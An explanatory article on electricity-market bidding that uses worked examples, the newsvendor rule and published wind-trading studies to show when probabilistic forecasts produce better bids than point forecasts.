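# Why probabilistic forecasts can lead to better bids in electricity markets than point forecasts

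## What must a bidder in an electricity market decide, and what can a forecast tell it?

Producers, retailers, large consumers and storage operators buy and sell electricity in wholesale markets, where each contract covers a set delivery period, such as an hour or a quarter of an hour. Supply has to match consumption at every moment and storing power in bulk is costly, so they make most of these deals before the power is produced. A wind farm operator sells tomorrow's output today, without knowing how hard the wind will blow. A retailer buys power before its customers have decided whether to turn on the heating.

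Both need a forecast, which can be either a point forecast or a probabilistic one. A point forecast is a single predicted value, usually the mean or the median. A probabilistic forecast gives the possible outcomes and their probabilities. According to the review *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (2026), researchers who forecast electricity prices long relied almost entirely on point forecasts, and turned to probabilistic ones as wind and solar power made prices more volatile. Whether a probabilistic forecast produces a better bid depends on what the bidder is allowed to submit and how the market charges for mistakes.

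### The auction

Most short-term electricity trade in Europe goes through the day-ahead market, an auction held the day before delivery. On EPEX SPOT, one of the larger power exchanges, members traded 542.1 TWh day-ahead in 2023 and 175.7 TWh on the day of delivery, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Europe continues move to 15-minute power market settlement, increasing value of flexibility* (2025).

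The operator of a 100 MW wind farm must decide today whether to sell a megawatt-hour that the farm may or may not produce between 17:00 and 18:00 tomorrow. According to Nord Pool's *Day-ahead market*, bidders learn at 10:00 Central European Time how much power the grid can carry between zones, and they have until 12:00 to submit final bids. The auction is blind, so bidders can't see each other's orders, and under the 2024 rules of EPEX SPOT (2024) the results came out from 12:57. At noon, the operator does not know its own output for that hour, the demand, the auction price, or the price it will later pay or receive for any deviation. Delivery is 12 to 36 hours away, depending on the hour.

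Exchanges across most of Europe pool their orders and run a single algorithm, EUPHEMIA. PCR PXs' *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (2024) explains that the algorithm accepts the set of orders that gives the greatest total benefit to buyers and sellers, plus the revenue from congested lines, without overloading the network. Pricing is uniform, so within a zone every ordinary accepted order for a period trades at the same price, whatever price its owner asked for. Suppose buyers want 100 MWh at any price. Wind farms offer 60 MWh at €0/MWh, one gas plant offers 50 MWh at €50/MWh and another offers 40 MWh at €90/MWh. The auction accepts all the wind and 40 MWh from the cheaper gas plant. The price is €50/MWh, which the wind farms also receive.

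If one wind farm here offers one more MWh, the gas plant sells one MWh less and the price stays at €50. A participant too small to affect the price is called a price-taker. Nearly all the simple results about bidding assume a price-taker, and they must be modified for a bidder large enough to lower the price by selling more.

A bid can be a volume or a curve. With a volume-only bid, the operator sells a fixed amount, such as 40 MWh, at whatever price the market sets. *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets* (Beykirch, Janke and Steinke, 2022) gives the example of a local energy system that bids this way through a middleman charging wholesale prices. A bidding curve states how much to sell or buy at each possible price. Its simplest form is a limit order, such as an order to sell 40 MWh if the price is at least €50 and nothing otherwise. The owner of a gas plant with fuel costs of €50 can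 write that order without forecasting tomorrow's price. But a curve adjusts the volume to the price, not to the wind, so a wind farm operator can use one to avoid selling when the price falls below zero but must still decide how much to offer at other prices.

European bidders chose such a volume for each hour until the auction of 30 September 2025, which introduced quarter-hour products for delivery from 1 October (NEMO Committee, *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented*, 2025). Ireland kept half-hours, and participants may still submit hourly orders, which the exchange matches against the shorter ones (EPEX SPOT, *15-minute products in Market Coupling*). The arithmetic below uses whole hours for simplicity, but the same method works for quarter-hours.

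### Intraday trading and the imbalance

Suppose the operator has sold its MWh at €50, and the next morning a new weather forecast puts the front two hours later, so the MWh disappears from the expected output. The operator can try to buy it back in the intraday market, which on EPEX SPOT runs around the clock until delivery. If someone sells it for €58, the operator loses €8. Trade across borders stops earlier. The EU's energy regulators' agency, ACER (2025), approved moving the closing time from 60 minutes before delivery to 30, and the Croatian grid operator's *Intraday 30 minute cross zonal gate closure time go live* (HOPS, 2026) gives 14 January 2026 as the start date for the first group of borders. By this stage the day-ahead price is public and the operator has a fairly good idea of its output, but it still doesn't know the imbalance price.

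If the operator does not buy the MWh back, it has an imbalance at delivery. ACER's *Methodology for the harmonisation of the main features of imbalance settlement* (2020) defines this as the difference between the metered volume and the final traded position, after some adjustments. The grid operator must offset the sum of everyone's imbalances by ordering power plants and other reserves to adjust up or down, and the cost of those orders helps set the imbalance price. That price is usually above the day-ahead price when the whole system is short and below it when the system has a surplus. The price spread is the imbalance price minus the day-ahead price.

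Two settlement rules matter for bidding. Under single-price settlement, everyone in an area settles at the same imbalance price for the period, whether they delivered too much or too little. Suppose the wind farm sold 40 MWh at €50/MWh, for €2,000, but delivers only 30 MWh. The system is short, and the imbalance price is €80/MWh. The farm pays €800 for the missing 10 MWh and keeps €1,200. It would have earned €1,500 by selling exactly 30 MWh at noon, so the error cost it €300. If it delivers 50 MWh instead, its surplus helps the system, and it receives €800 for the extra 10 MWh. It ends with €2,800, which is €300 more than it would have earned by selling all 50 MWh at noon.

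Two-price settlement takes that gain away. Deviations that worsen the system's imbalance get the imbalance price, and deviations that help get only the day-ahead price. The farm that delivers 30 still ends with €1,200. The one that delivers 50 gets €50 per MWh for its surplus and ends with €2,500, exactly what a perfect forecast of its output would have earned it. For a single MWh of deviation, with a day-ahead price of €50, the gain or loss against having sold the true output at noon is:

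| Deviation and rule | System short, imbalance price €80 | System in surplus, imbalance price €30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MWh too little, single price | −€30 | +€20 |
| 1 MWh too much, single price | +€30 | −€20 |
| 1 MWh too little, two prices | −€30 | €0 |
| 1 MWh too much, two prices | €0 | −€20 |

Under two-price imbalance settlement, a deviation from the volume sold can at best break even, so the best volume to sell depends on the spread of possible outputs and usually differs from their average. Under one-price settlement, a bidder who cares only about average profit mostly needs to predict whether the imbalance price will be above or below the day-ahead price.

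Single pricing is now the norm in Europe. According to Compass Lexecon's *Assessment of the Imbalance Settlement Harmonisation Methodology* (2026), only the Netherlands, Spain and Portugal still used dual pricing by June 2026, and Spain applied it in only about two thirds of settlement periods. Dual pricing in the EU also differs somewhat from the textbook two-price rule. ACER requires only that the prices for the two directions differ, and it lets the grid operator pay for helpful deviations at a reference price drawn from reserve bids instead of at the day-ahead price. Many studies of wind bidding use the textbook rule, so the gains they report do not carry over directly to a wind farm in Germany or France today.

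### One hour, four forecasts

Suppose that at noon a forecaster runs ten equally likely versions of tomorrow's weather through a model of the wind farm and gets these outputs, in MWh, for the hour from 17:00 to 18:00: 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 30, 50, 60, 75 and 85. These outputs are called scenarios, and they contain all the information in the other forms of forecast.

The mean is 40 MWh. Most point forecasts are meant to estimate the mean, which is the value with the smallest expected squared error. The median, which has the smallest expected absolute error, is 30 MWh. The mean is higher because a few very windy scenarios pull it up. An operator who sells 40 MWh falls short in six of the ten scenarios, but could not learn that from a point forecast of 40 MWh.

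Quantiles partly describe the distribution of possible outcomes. A quantile is the value that the outcome will stay below with a stated probability. With ten scenarios, we can take it to be the lowest value that at least the stated share of scenarios do not exceed, so the 25% quantile is 20 MWh and the 75% quantile is 60 MWh. Forecasters often produce quantiles without any weather scenarios. Pinson (2013), in *Wind Energy*, describes a widely used method that builds them around a point forecast, using the errors of earlier forecasts in similar conditions. The method is weakest at the extremes, below about 5% and above about 95%, where past observations are few.

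A full set of quantiles is as good as scenarios for a single hour, but not for several hours together. For example, the farm might have an equal chance of producing 20 or 60 MWh in each of two neighbouring hours. If the uncertainty is about how strong the wind will be all evening, both hours will be low or both high, and the total will be 40 or 120 MWh. If the uncertainty is about whether a short burst of wind arrives before or after 18:00, one hour will be high and the other low, and the total will always be 80 MWh. The quantiles for each hour are the same in both cases, but an operator with a battery beside the turbines would plan very differently in the second, since it could count on moving energy from one hour to the next.

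To keep this information the forecaster needs the joint distribution, and in practice that means scenarios that run through the whole day. Pinson builds them from the hourly forecasts in three steps:

1. Look up where each past output fell in its forecast distribution (at the 30% point, say) and convert that position into a value on a standard bell curve.
2. Measure how these values have moved together between hours and places.
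3. Draw new sets of values with the same co-movement, and convert each one back into megawatt-hours through that hour's own quantiles.

For wind power in western Denmark he drew a dozen such trajectories, covering five zones up to 43 hours ahead.

Different variables can also move together. A windy evening often brings high output and a low price, so a bidder who multiplies average output by average price will tend to overstate its income. Beykirch and colleagues sort forecasts by how much information they give, from expected values, through separate distributions for each quantity and pairwise distributions, to the full joint distribution. They ask which is the simplest type that still allows the best possible bid, and it is often one of the simpler ones.

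### How forecasters score a distribution

A point forecast can be checked against what happened, but a single outcome hardly ever proves a distribution wrong. Forecasters instead judge distributions by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, a 25% quantile is calibrated if output falls below it on a quarter of all occasions. Sharpness is how narrow the distribution is. A forecaster who issues last year's spread of outputs every day may be well calibrated over the year, but the forecast would be so wide that it would be nearly useless for tomorrow's bid.

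Calibration directly affects a bidder's bids. If an operator wants to sell the 25% quantile of its output, but output falls below the forecast of that quantile 40% of the time, the operator will sell too much day after day.

The pinball score combines the two properties in one measure of error for a quantile forecast. For a quantile *q* at probability level *α* and an observed value *y*, it is

$$L(y,q)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

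A lower score is better. For the 75% quantile of 60 MWh above, the score is 0.75 × 20 = 15 if the farm produces 80 MWh and 0.25 × 20 = 5 if it produces 40 MWh. Most outcomes should fall below a high quantile, so the score penalizes an outcome above it more heavily. The weights also mean that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the quantile they believe. Raising *q* by one MWh adds 1 − *α* to the score when the outcome is below *q* and subtracts *α* when it is above, and these changes balance on average exactly when the outcome has probability *α* of being below *q*. For the median, the score is half the absolute error.

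The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to the whole distribution. It equals twice the pinball score averaged over all probability levels from 0 to 100%. It has the same unit as the forecast quantity, here MWh, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error, so it puts point forecasts and full distributions on the same scale.

*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) used the pinball score to judge live forecasts for a 3.6 GW wind and solar portfolio in Great Britain. For three months, teams submitted nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for every half-hour of the following day. Most of the top five teams were well calibrated. One of them, UI BUD, had a substantial and consistent bias towards forecasting too much, yet it had the lowest (best) daytime score of any team. A good score therefore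 doesn't guarantee that every quantile is well calibrated, and a bidder may need one particular quantile.

Pinson takes from the meteorologist Allan Murphy a distinction between a forecast's quality, which is how well it describes what happens, and its value, which is what a user gains by acting on it. He found it unclear how far an improvement in quality raises value. Value is what matters to a bidder. To measure how much value a distribution adds over a point forecast, we can find the best bid that each permits, settle both bids against the same outputs and prices, and take the difference in profit. If the two bids are the same, the distribution adds no profit, however much better its CRPS.

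## Why can the best single-number forecast lead to the wrong bid?

The mean forecast can be a poor bid when selling too much and selling too little cost different amounts. Suppose a wind farm's output for one hour tomorrow is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 MWh, and the day-ahead price is €50/MWh. Under two-price settlement, the operator expects to lose €15 for each MWh it falls short of the volume it sold and €5 for each MWh it produces beyond that volume, compared with selling its exact output at the day-ahead price.

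The best point forecast is 50 MWh, which is both the mean and the median. An operator that bids this amount expects to earn €2,500. But half the time output falls short, by 25 MWh on average, and the average penalty is €375. The other half of the time, the farm produces 25 MWh too much on average, and the average penalty is €125. Across all hours the penalty averages €250, so the average income is €2,250.

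Now suppose the operator sells only 25 MWh. It falls short one time in four, by 12.5 MWh on average, which costs €187.50. The other three times it has a surplus, which averages 37.5 MWh and also costs €187.50. The overall average cost is therefore €187.50, and the operator earns €62.50 more per hour on average by selling half of what it expects to produce than by selling all of it.

The first operator mistakenly treated the profit from the average outcome as the average profit. The two are equal if profit rises with output at a constant rate, because good and bad outcomes then cancel. Here the rate changes at the volume sold. After a sale of 50 MWh, each extra MWh adds €65 of income while the farm is short (the €50 price plus the €15 it no longer loses), but only €45 once the farm has a surplus. A 10 MWh shortfall therefore reduces profit by more than a 10 MWh surplus increases it.

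### The best bid under two-price settlement

Let *x* be the volume sold, *Y* the uncertain output, and *F*(*x*) the probability that output is at or below *x*. Write *c_d* for the expected loss per MWh of deficit and *c_s* for the expected loss per MWh of surplus. A price-taker's income is the day-ahead price times its output, minus the imbalance cost. The bid has no effect on the first part, so a risk-neutral operator, who cares only about average profit, needs only to minimise the average imbalance cost:

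$$E[C(x)] = c_d\,E[(x-Y)^+] + c_s\,E[(Y-x)^+]$$

The notation (·)⁺ means the amount in brackets if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

Suppose the operator sells one more MWh. If output turns out below *x*, the deficit grows by one MWh, which costs *c_d*. If output turns out above *x*, the surplus shrinks by one MWh, which saves *c_s*. The first case has probability *F*(*x*) and the second has probability 1 − *F*(*x*), so the extra MWh is worth selling as long as *c_s*(1 − *F*(*x*)) is greater than *c_d F*(*x*). The two are equal at the best bid *x\**:

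$$F(x^*) = \frac{c_s}{c_s+c_d}$$

*F* never falls as *x* rises, so selling more past this point is never worthwhile. With losses of €5 and €15, the right-hand side is 5/20, so the best bid is the 25% quantile of output.

This cost function equals the pinball score from the previous section at probability level *c_s*/(*c_s* + *c_d*), multiplied by *c_s* + *c_d*. For this operator, reducing the average pinball score of its 25% quantile by 1 MWh therefore saves €20 an hour on average.

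The rule works for any shape of distribution. For the ten scenarios in the previous section, with the same two losses, selling the mean of 40 MWh costs an average of €220, while selling the 25% quantile of 20 MWh costs an average of €130.

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor rule. A seller buys newspapers for €1 each and sells them for €4, and unsold copies are worthless. Stocking one copy too few costs €3 in lost profit and stocking one too many costs €1, so the seller should stock the 3/(3 + 1) = 75% quantile of demand.

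The survey *Operational Research* (2023) traces the model to banking. Edgeworth's *The mathematical theory of banking* (1888) dealt with how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals it cannot predict. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951) gave the problem its modern form. In this model, an organisation chooses its stock before it knows the demand. It pays for every unit it buys and stores, and suffers a loss when it runs out. Leaving aside bulk discounts and any fixed penalty for running out, it should add stock until the cost of one more unit equals the probability that a customer will want that unit, times the value of having it if one does. The newspaper seller reaches this point when the probability of selling one more copy is 25%, because €1 is 25% of €4.

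Some earlier writers chose an acceptable probability of running out and calculated the stock from it. Arrow and colleagues instead derived the probability from the costs. An operator who always sells the 25% quantile because it sounds prudent is using the older method.

The wind version came half a century later. Dent, Bialek and Hobbs, in *Opportunity Cost Bidding by Wind Generators in Forward Markets*, credit J. B. Bremnes (2004) with the first closed formula for the volume a wind farm should sell. The best volume, *x\**, can also be above the mean. Poolla (2011), in *Selling Random Energy*, analysed a market that pays nothing for surplus power and charges a price *q* for each missing MWh. Each surplus MWh loses the whole day-ahead price *p*, each missing one loses *q* − *p*, and the rule reduces to *F*(*x\**) = *p*/*q*. At the prices he gives as typical, *p* = $50 and *q* = $60, the producer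 should sell the 83% quantile.

### Why averages are enough for the penalties

The €15 and €5 are average costs, because at noon the operator does not know which direction of deviation will carry a penalty. The previous section's price gaps were €30 in a shortage and €20 in a surplus. If the operator estimates a 50% chance of a shortage, a 25% chance of a surplus, and a 25% chance that no correction is needed, a missing MWh costs 0.5 × €30 = €15 on average and an extra MWh costs 0.25 × €20 = €5.

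The operator can plug these averages into the formula and ignore how widely the penalties vary. *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts* (Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson, 2013) proved this for a price-taker whose output is independent of the penalties. The cost is a penalty multiplied by a deviation, so doubling the penalty doubles the cost, and high and low penalties average out. The bid still requires a distribution for output, not just an average, because the cost per MWh changes where output crosses the volume sold.

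Independence between penalties and a farm's output is a strong assumption in a region with many wind farms. If the wind drops at one farm, it has probably dropped at the others too, so the system is short of power when this farm is. Dent and colleagues derived a more general rule for this case, which requires the operator to know the expected penalties at each level of the farm's output. Suppose that in the 100 MWh example the expected loss per missing MWh is €25 when output is below 50 MWh and €5 when it is above. The average is still €15, but a farm that sells less than 50 MWh has a deficit only when its output is below 50 MWh, so it expects to lose €25 per missing MWh. Its best bid falls from 25 to about 17 MWh.

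If surplus penalties rise when the wind is strong, the operator should instead sell more than the simple formula suggests, so the net effect depends on which penalty changes more with the wind. Dent and colleagues argue that shortages usually matter more where the cost of conventional power rises ever more steeply with the amount needed. A lack of wind then raises the price by more than an equal excess lowers it, so the operator should sell less.

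### How much the better bid gains

For an output spread evenly over a range of width *W*, the average cost of selling the mean is *W*(*c_s* + *c_d*)/8. The average cost of selling the best quantile is *W c_s c_d*/(2(*c_s* + *c_d*)). The saving is the difference:

$$\text{saving} = \frac{W\,(c_d-c_s)^2}{8\,(c_s+c_d)}$$

The table applies this to the 100 MWh farm. The two losses always add up to €20, so the cost of selling the mean stays constant.

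| Loss per MWh of surplus / deficit | Best bid | Cost of selling 50 MWh | Cost of the best bid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 / €10 | 50 MWh | €250 | €250 | €0 |
| €8 / €12 | 40 MWh | €250 | €240 | €10 |
| €5 / €15 | 25 MWh | €250 | €187.50 | €62.50 |
| €2 / €18 | 10 MWh | €250 | €90 | €160 |

Adjusting the bid saves little when the two losses differ modestly, because the saving depends on the square of the difference between them. When one loss is 50% larger than the other, the operator should sell 40 MWh instead of 50, but this saves only 4% of the imbalance cost.

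With equal losses, the formula picks the median. The saving is zero here because the median is also the mean, but the two can differ in a lopsided distribution, as they do in the ten scenarios. With a loss of €10 per MWh in both directions, the best bid for those scenarios is their median of 30 MWh, which costs €200 on average. Bidding their mean of 40 MWh costs €220. So even with symmetric penalties, an operator may gain by asking for a median forecast instead of a mean forecast.

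The saving is also proportional to the width of the distribution. Suppose a better weather model narrows the possible output to between 40 and 60 MWh, with losses of €5 and €15 per MWh. The best bid is now the 25% quantile, 45 MWh, which costs €37.50 on average, compared with €50 for selling the mean. The saving has fallen from €62.50 to €12.50. It is still a quarter of the cost of selling the mean, but that cost is a fifth of what it was. The same scaling holds for other shapes if all the deviations from the mean shrink by the same factor. For the uniform case, Poolla gives the loss from forecast errors in terms of the standard deviation, and the loss grows linearly with it.

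A sharper forecast also helps an operator who keeps selling the mean. Halving the original range would save that operator €125, twice as much as switching to the right quantile of the original distribution. Trading studies need to separate the two effects, since a new forecasting system often provides both a better central estimate and a usable distribution.

The saving of €62.50 is 25% of the imbalance cost but only 2.8% of the income of €2,250. The second percentage is much smaller because most of a wind farm's income comes from the energy itself, and the bid can only change the part lost to imbalances. A reader comparing results from different markets has to check which percentage each study uses.

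Dent and colleagues calculated how much more a farm would earn from the optimal bid than from selling its expected output. The farm's output had a bell-shaped distribution, with a mean of 50% of capacity and a standard deviation of 12.5%. They varied the price for missing energy up to five times the forward price (the price at which the farm sells in advance) and the price for surplus energy down to a fifth of it. The optimal bid earned at most a few percent more unless missing energy cost several times the forward price, in which case the gain became large. A farm can usually lose no more than the forward price on a surplus MWh, but its loss on a missing MWh has no such limit.

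Real penalties were often much smaller. In Britain in 2008, over a wide range of prices, a missing MWh cost about 20% more than the forward price on average, and a surplus MWh earned about 30% less. With those penalties and the same bell-shaped distribution, the optimal bid raises income by about 0.2%.

### When the mean is enough

The mean is enough when profit is linear in the uncertain quantity. A plant that is certain to deliver 100 MWh at the market price earns, on average, 100 times the average price, however widely the price varies. For the same reason, the newsvendor formula can use just the expected penalties.

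It is also sufficient when the cost grows with the square of the error. Suppose the grid operator charged €0.30 times the square of the deviation in MWh, whichever its direction. The average cost would be

$$E[0.3\,(x-Y)^2] = 0.3\,(x-\mu)^2 + 0.3\,\sigma^2$$

where μ is the mean and σ² the variance of output. The operator can make the first term zero by selling the mean, and it can do nothing about the second. For the 100 MWh farm, selling 50 MWh would cost €250 on average and selling 25 MWh would cost €437.50. Uncertainty still costs this operator money, but knowing how uncertain the output is would not change its bid.

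Economists call this property certainty equivalence, and it extends to sequences of decisions. In *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, Theil (1957) considered a planner who acts in several periods and can use new information before each action. He showed that, under certain conditions, the planner's best first action is the same as if every uncertain element were sure to equal its mean.

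Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, credit the result to Theil and to Herbert Simon (1956) and set out its conditions. The payoff must be quadratic, and next period's situation must depend linearly on the present one and the action taken. Hansen and Sargent also assume normally distributed shocks with a mean of zero. The planner can then first solve the problem as though the future were known, and then substitute mean forecasts for the unknown values. More uncertainty makes the planner worse off but doesn't change the best action.

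Electricity trading often breaks these conditions. Under two-price settlement, profit has a kink at the volume sold. Physical limits also create kinks, because a full battery can't charge any further and a plant's output can't go below zero. A bidder whose problem has no kinks and no binding limits may gain nothing from a probabilistic forecast, so a study that finds no benefit for such a bidder could be correct.

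### Is one quantile enough?

A quantile is also a single number, so if the operator should sell 25 MWh, the forecaster could send 25. The problem would then seem to be sending the mean rather than sending one number.

Gneiting (2011) showed in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* that a quantile is the best point forecast when the loss has one rate for overprediction and another for underprediction, and that the quantile's level depends on the two rates. He also showed that any loss function for which quantiles are the best point forecasts must belong to a general family that includes this one.

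But a forecaster who doesn't know what errors will cost the user has to guess which number the user needs. In his earlier *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always reported the true mean, while the "optimist" always said 5 and the "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had by far the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast. Gneiting then added a forecaster who knew the scoring rule in advance and reported the best number for it. For absolute error, this forecaster reported the median, which was less than half the mean, and scored 0.86.

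An operator's needs change from hour to hour because the expected penalties do. Suppose the 100 MWh farm faces the same price gaps of €30 and €20 in a second hour, but the system is now likely to have a surplus. The chance of a shortage is 10% and the chance of a surplus is 60%. The expected loss is €3 per missing MWh and €12 per surplus MWh, and the best bid is the 80% quantile, or 80 MWh. The average imbalance costs over the two hours are:

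| Bid | First hour | Second hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean in both hours | €250 | €187.50 | €437.50 |
| 25% quantile in both hours | €187.50 | €346.90 | €534.40 |
| Best quantile for each hour | €187.50 | €120 | €307.50 |

An operator who has bought only the 25% quantile does worse over the two hours than one who has only the mean.

These shifts happen in real markets. Dent and colleagues estimate that the average British penalty for missing energy was about 40% of the forward price in 2004 and 20% in 2008, while the surplus penalty was about 30% in both years. The formula therefore gives the 43% quantile as the best volume to sell in 2004 and the 60% quantile in 2008. Zugno and colleagues found much faster changes in eastern Denmark, where on one day the best bid was close to the farm's full capacity in the first hours and close to zero in the last. But they forecast the direction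 of the system's imbalance only one hour ahead. A bidder at noon the day before would be less sure of it and should expect milder swings.

The best quantile to sell can vary even within one hour, because the expected penalties may depend on the day-ahead price, which the operator doesn't know when it bids. Dent and colleagues give the example of a farm whose expected deficit penalty is 20% of the day-ahead price and whose expected surplus penalty is £10 less than 30% of that price. The farm should sell the 33% quantile at a price of £50 and the 50% quantile at £100. It can do this with a bidding curve, which requires a different quantile at each price. If the ratio between the penalties is the same at every price, one volume is enough. If the surplus penalty falls relative to the deficit penalty as the price rises, the best volume also falls, and some markets do not accept such a curve.

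A forecaster who knows the operator's expected penalties can send one number per hour, or one per price if the operator bids a curve. Otherwise, the forecaster has to send the distribution, or enough quantiles for the operator to choose from. The same forecast can serve customers with different penalties, and the operator can revise its estimate of the penalties shortly before the auction without asking for a new wind forecast. Zugno and colleagues used quantiles at steps of ten percentage points and interpolated linearly between them.

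An operator who receives only a mean forecast can still build a distribution from its own records of past forecast errors, much like the method Pinson describes. A trader who habitually sells a tenth less than the forecast is using a crude version of this. A fair study therefore compares probabilistic forecasts with what a competent trader would do with the point forecast, which may well be better than selling the mean unchanged.

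### The value of the stochastic solution

The operations researcher John Birge gave a name to the gain from using a distribution in 1982. A "stochastic solution" is a decision that someone reaches by maximising average profit over all the possible outcomes. The value of the stochastic solution is the difference between the average profit from that decision and the average profit from the decision that would be best if the uncertain quantity were sure to equal its mean. If π(*x*, *Y*) is the profit from bid *x* when output is *Y*, and *x̄* is the bid that treats the mean as certain, then

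$$\text{VSS} = E[\pi(x^*,Y)] - E[\pi(\bar{x},Y)]$$

In the 100 MWh example, *x̄* is 50 and *x\** is 25, so the value is €2,312.50 − €2,250 = €62.50. Both terms are profits averaged over the whole distribution. The calculation leaves out the €2,500 that the first operator counted on, because that is the profit in a case that almost never happens.

A wind producer with perfect foresight would earn €2,500 on average, €187.50 more than with the best bid made without it. Economists call this difference the expected value of perfect information. It comes from not knowing the wind, so no choice of bid can recover it, but a better weather forecast can recover some of it.

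The value of the stochastic solution is zero under certainty equivalence and is never negative, because *x\** is by definition the bid with the highest average profit. Its size depends on using the mean as the baseline. For the ten scenarios, with losses of €5 and €15, the value is €220 − €130 = €90. But an operator who sold the median of 30 MWh would pay €150, and so would get €70 of that €90 from a point forecast alone.

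The calculation also uses the same distribution and expected penalties both to choose the bid and to judge it. A real operator's profit depends on the actual wind and penalties, so if its estimates of either are wrong, the quantile bid can earn less than bidding the mean.

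## How much have wind and solar producers gained by bidding from a distribution?

In tests, wind and solar producers have usually earned more by bidding from a distribution than by bidding a point forecast, but the gain varies a lot. Zugno and colleagues found gains of 0.5% to 1% of income for wind farms in eastern Denmark. Alessandrini, Davò and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the economic impact of different wind power forecast systems*, found a gain of 23% for a wind farm in Italy. Most such tests are backtests, in which researchers calculate what each bid would have earned in past hours.

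Gains differ between studies partly because the plants and markets differ, but a lot also depends on what the researchers assume the bidder knows and can do. A producer with a distribution can bid the quantile that suits its penalties. In some studies, the producer also knows those penalties better than any real trader could, or can correct its position in a later market. These advantages can be worth more than the distribution.

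### The first demonstrations

Roulston, Kaplan and colleagues (2003), in *Using medium-range weather forcasts to improve the value of wind energy production*, simulated a wind farm in Oxfordshire in 1999 and 2000. They converted wind speeds measured at a test site into output with an idealised turbine curve. The farm promised a volume one to ten days ahead, at a fixed £10/MWh. It got nothing for a surplus and had to buy any shortfall at the spot price, which they took to be the price of the most expensive plant running in that half-hour. Poolla later analysed this kind of market, in which the best volume is the quantile of forecast output at the probability level given by £10 divided by the expected spot price.

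The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts supplied one high-resolution weather forecast and an ensemble of 51 at lower resolution, 50 of them run from slightly altered starting conditions. The simplest bidder used only records of output at that time of year. Others either treated the high-resolution forecast as certain or found the ten past days with the most similar forecasts and used the output on those days as a distribution.

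At short lead times, using weather forecasts instead of seasonal records doubled the farm's net income, and most of that gain came from the single forecast. Bidding from the ten similar days did better than treating the forecast as certain. Using the ensemble to find the similar days raised net income by up to a further 20%, but only for promises made more than a day ahead, with the largest gain at four days. For promises made one day ahead, the farm did at least as well without the ensemble, by building its own distribution from a point forecast and its records.

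These percentages are large partly because the simulated market paid nothing for unsold output, so a farm risked its whole income when it chose a volume. Under two-price settlement, it would risk only the part that it loses to imbalances. The bidder knew only what spot price to expect for the season and time of day.

Bremnes (2004), in *Probabilistic wind power forecasts using local quantile regression*, estimated the quantiles of output directly from the forecasts of HIRLAM, a regional weather model. Giebel and Denhard (2017), in *Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting*, report that in his Norwegian test, bidding the pure HIRLAM forecast earned about 75% to 79% of what a producer with no forecast errors would have earned, depending on how far ahead the bid was. His method earned about 79% to 86%. If the low ends of the two ranges are for bids made equally far ahead, and so are the high ends,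 his method cut the income lost to forecast errors by between a sixth and a third.

Some of this gain may come from correcting the weather forecast rather than from bidding a quantile. Raw weather-model output often has systematic errors at a particular site, and a statistical method fitted to local data removes many of them. That correction would also help an operator who bids the mean.

### Choosing the quantile from average penalties

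Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis (2007), in *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, tested quantile bids for a wind farm of several megawatts in the Dutch market over a year. Their loss function gives the producer's cost for each possible difference between the volume sold and the output. With one rate for surpluses and another for shortages, the bid with the lowest expected loss is the quantile from the previous section. The rates can also reflect a particular producer's sensitivity to imbalance costs.

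The quantile bids, calculated from yearly or quarterly average rates, earned the farm more revenue than it could get using point forecasts. The Dutch rules were not a pure two-price system, since a deviation could occasionally earn money. Zugno and colleagues cite an argument that producers cannot exploit this, because when they bid, they can still expect a deviation to lose money. The quantile rule requires only that deviations lose money in expectation, so it still works under the Dutch rules.

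The gain also depends on whether producers use yearly or quarterly averages of the penalties. Suppose the 100 MWh farm from the previous section loses €5 per surplus MWh and €15 per missing MWh in winter, and the reverse in summer. Averaged over the year, both losses are €10. An operator who knows only the yearly averages sells the median, 50 MWh. This is also the mean, so the operator gains nothing by having a distribution instead of a point forecast. An operator with the same distribution who knows the seasonal averages sells 25 MWh in winter and 75 MWh in summer, and saves an average of €62.50 an hour. Seasonal averages from earlier years are useful only if the pattern repeats.

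### Forecasting the penalties for every hour

Zugno and colleagues simulated a portfolio of wind farms in eastern Denmark from March to December 2008, under two-price settlement. For each hour, they forecast the chance and size of each penalty and sold the quantile that the resulting expected penalties implied. They also tested bids restricted to within 10% or 20% of the point forecast.

The table shows their results per megawatt of capacity over the ten months. The last column shows the part of the imbalance that was penalized because it worsened the system's position.

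| Bid | Income | Imbalance cost | Reduction in cost | Total imbalance | Penalised imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | €94,436 | €4,077 | | 485 MWh | 207 MWh |
| Best quantile, no limit | €94,890 | €3,623 | 11% | 1,272 MWh | 269 MWh |
| Quantile, within 10% of point forecast | €95,053 | €3,460 | 15% | 491 MWh | 183 MWh |
| Quantile, within 20% of point forecast | €95,405 | €3,108 | 24% | 526 MWh | 173 MWh |

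Even a perfect forecast of output would have raised income by only 4.3%, because the portfolio lost so little to imbalances. Bids limited to within 20% of the point forecast raised income by 1%, about a quarter of the gain from a perfect forecast.

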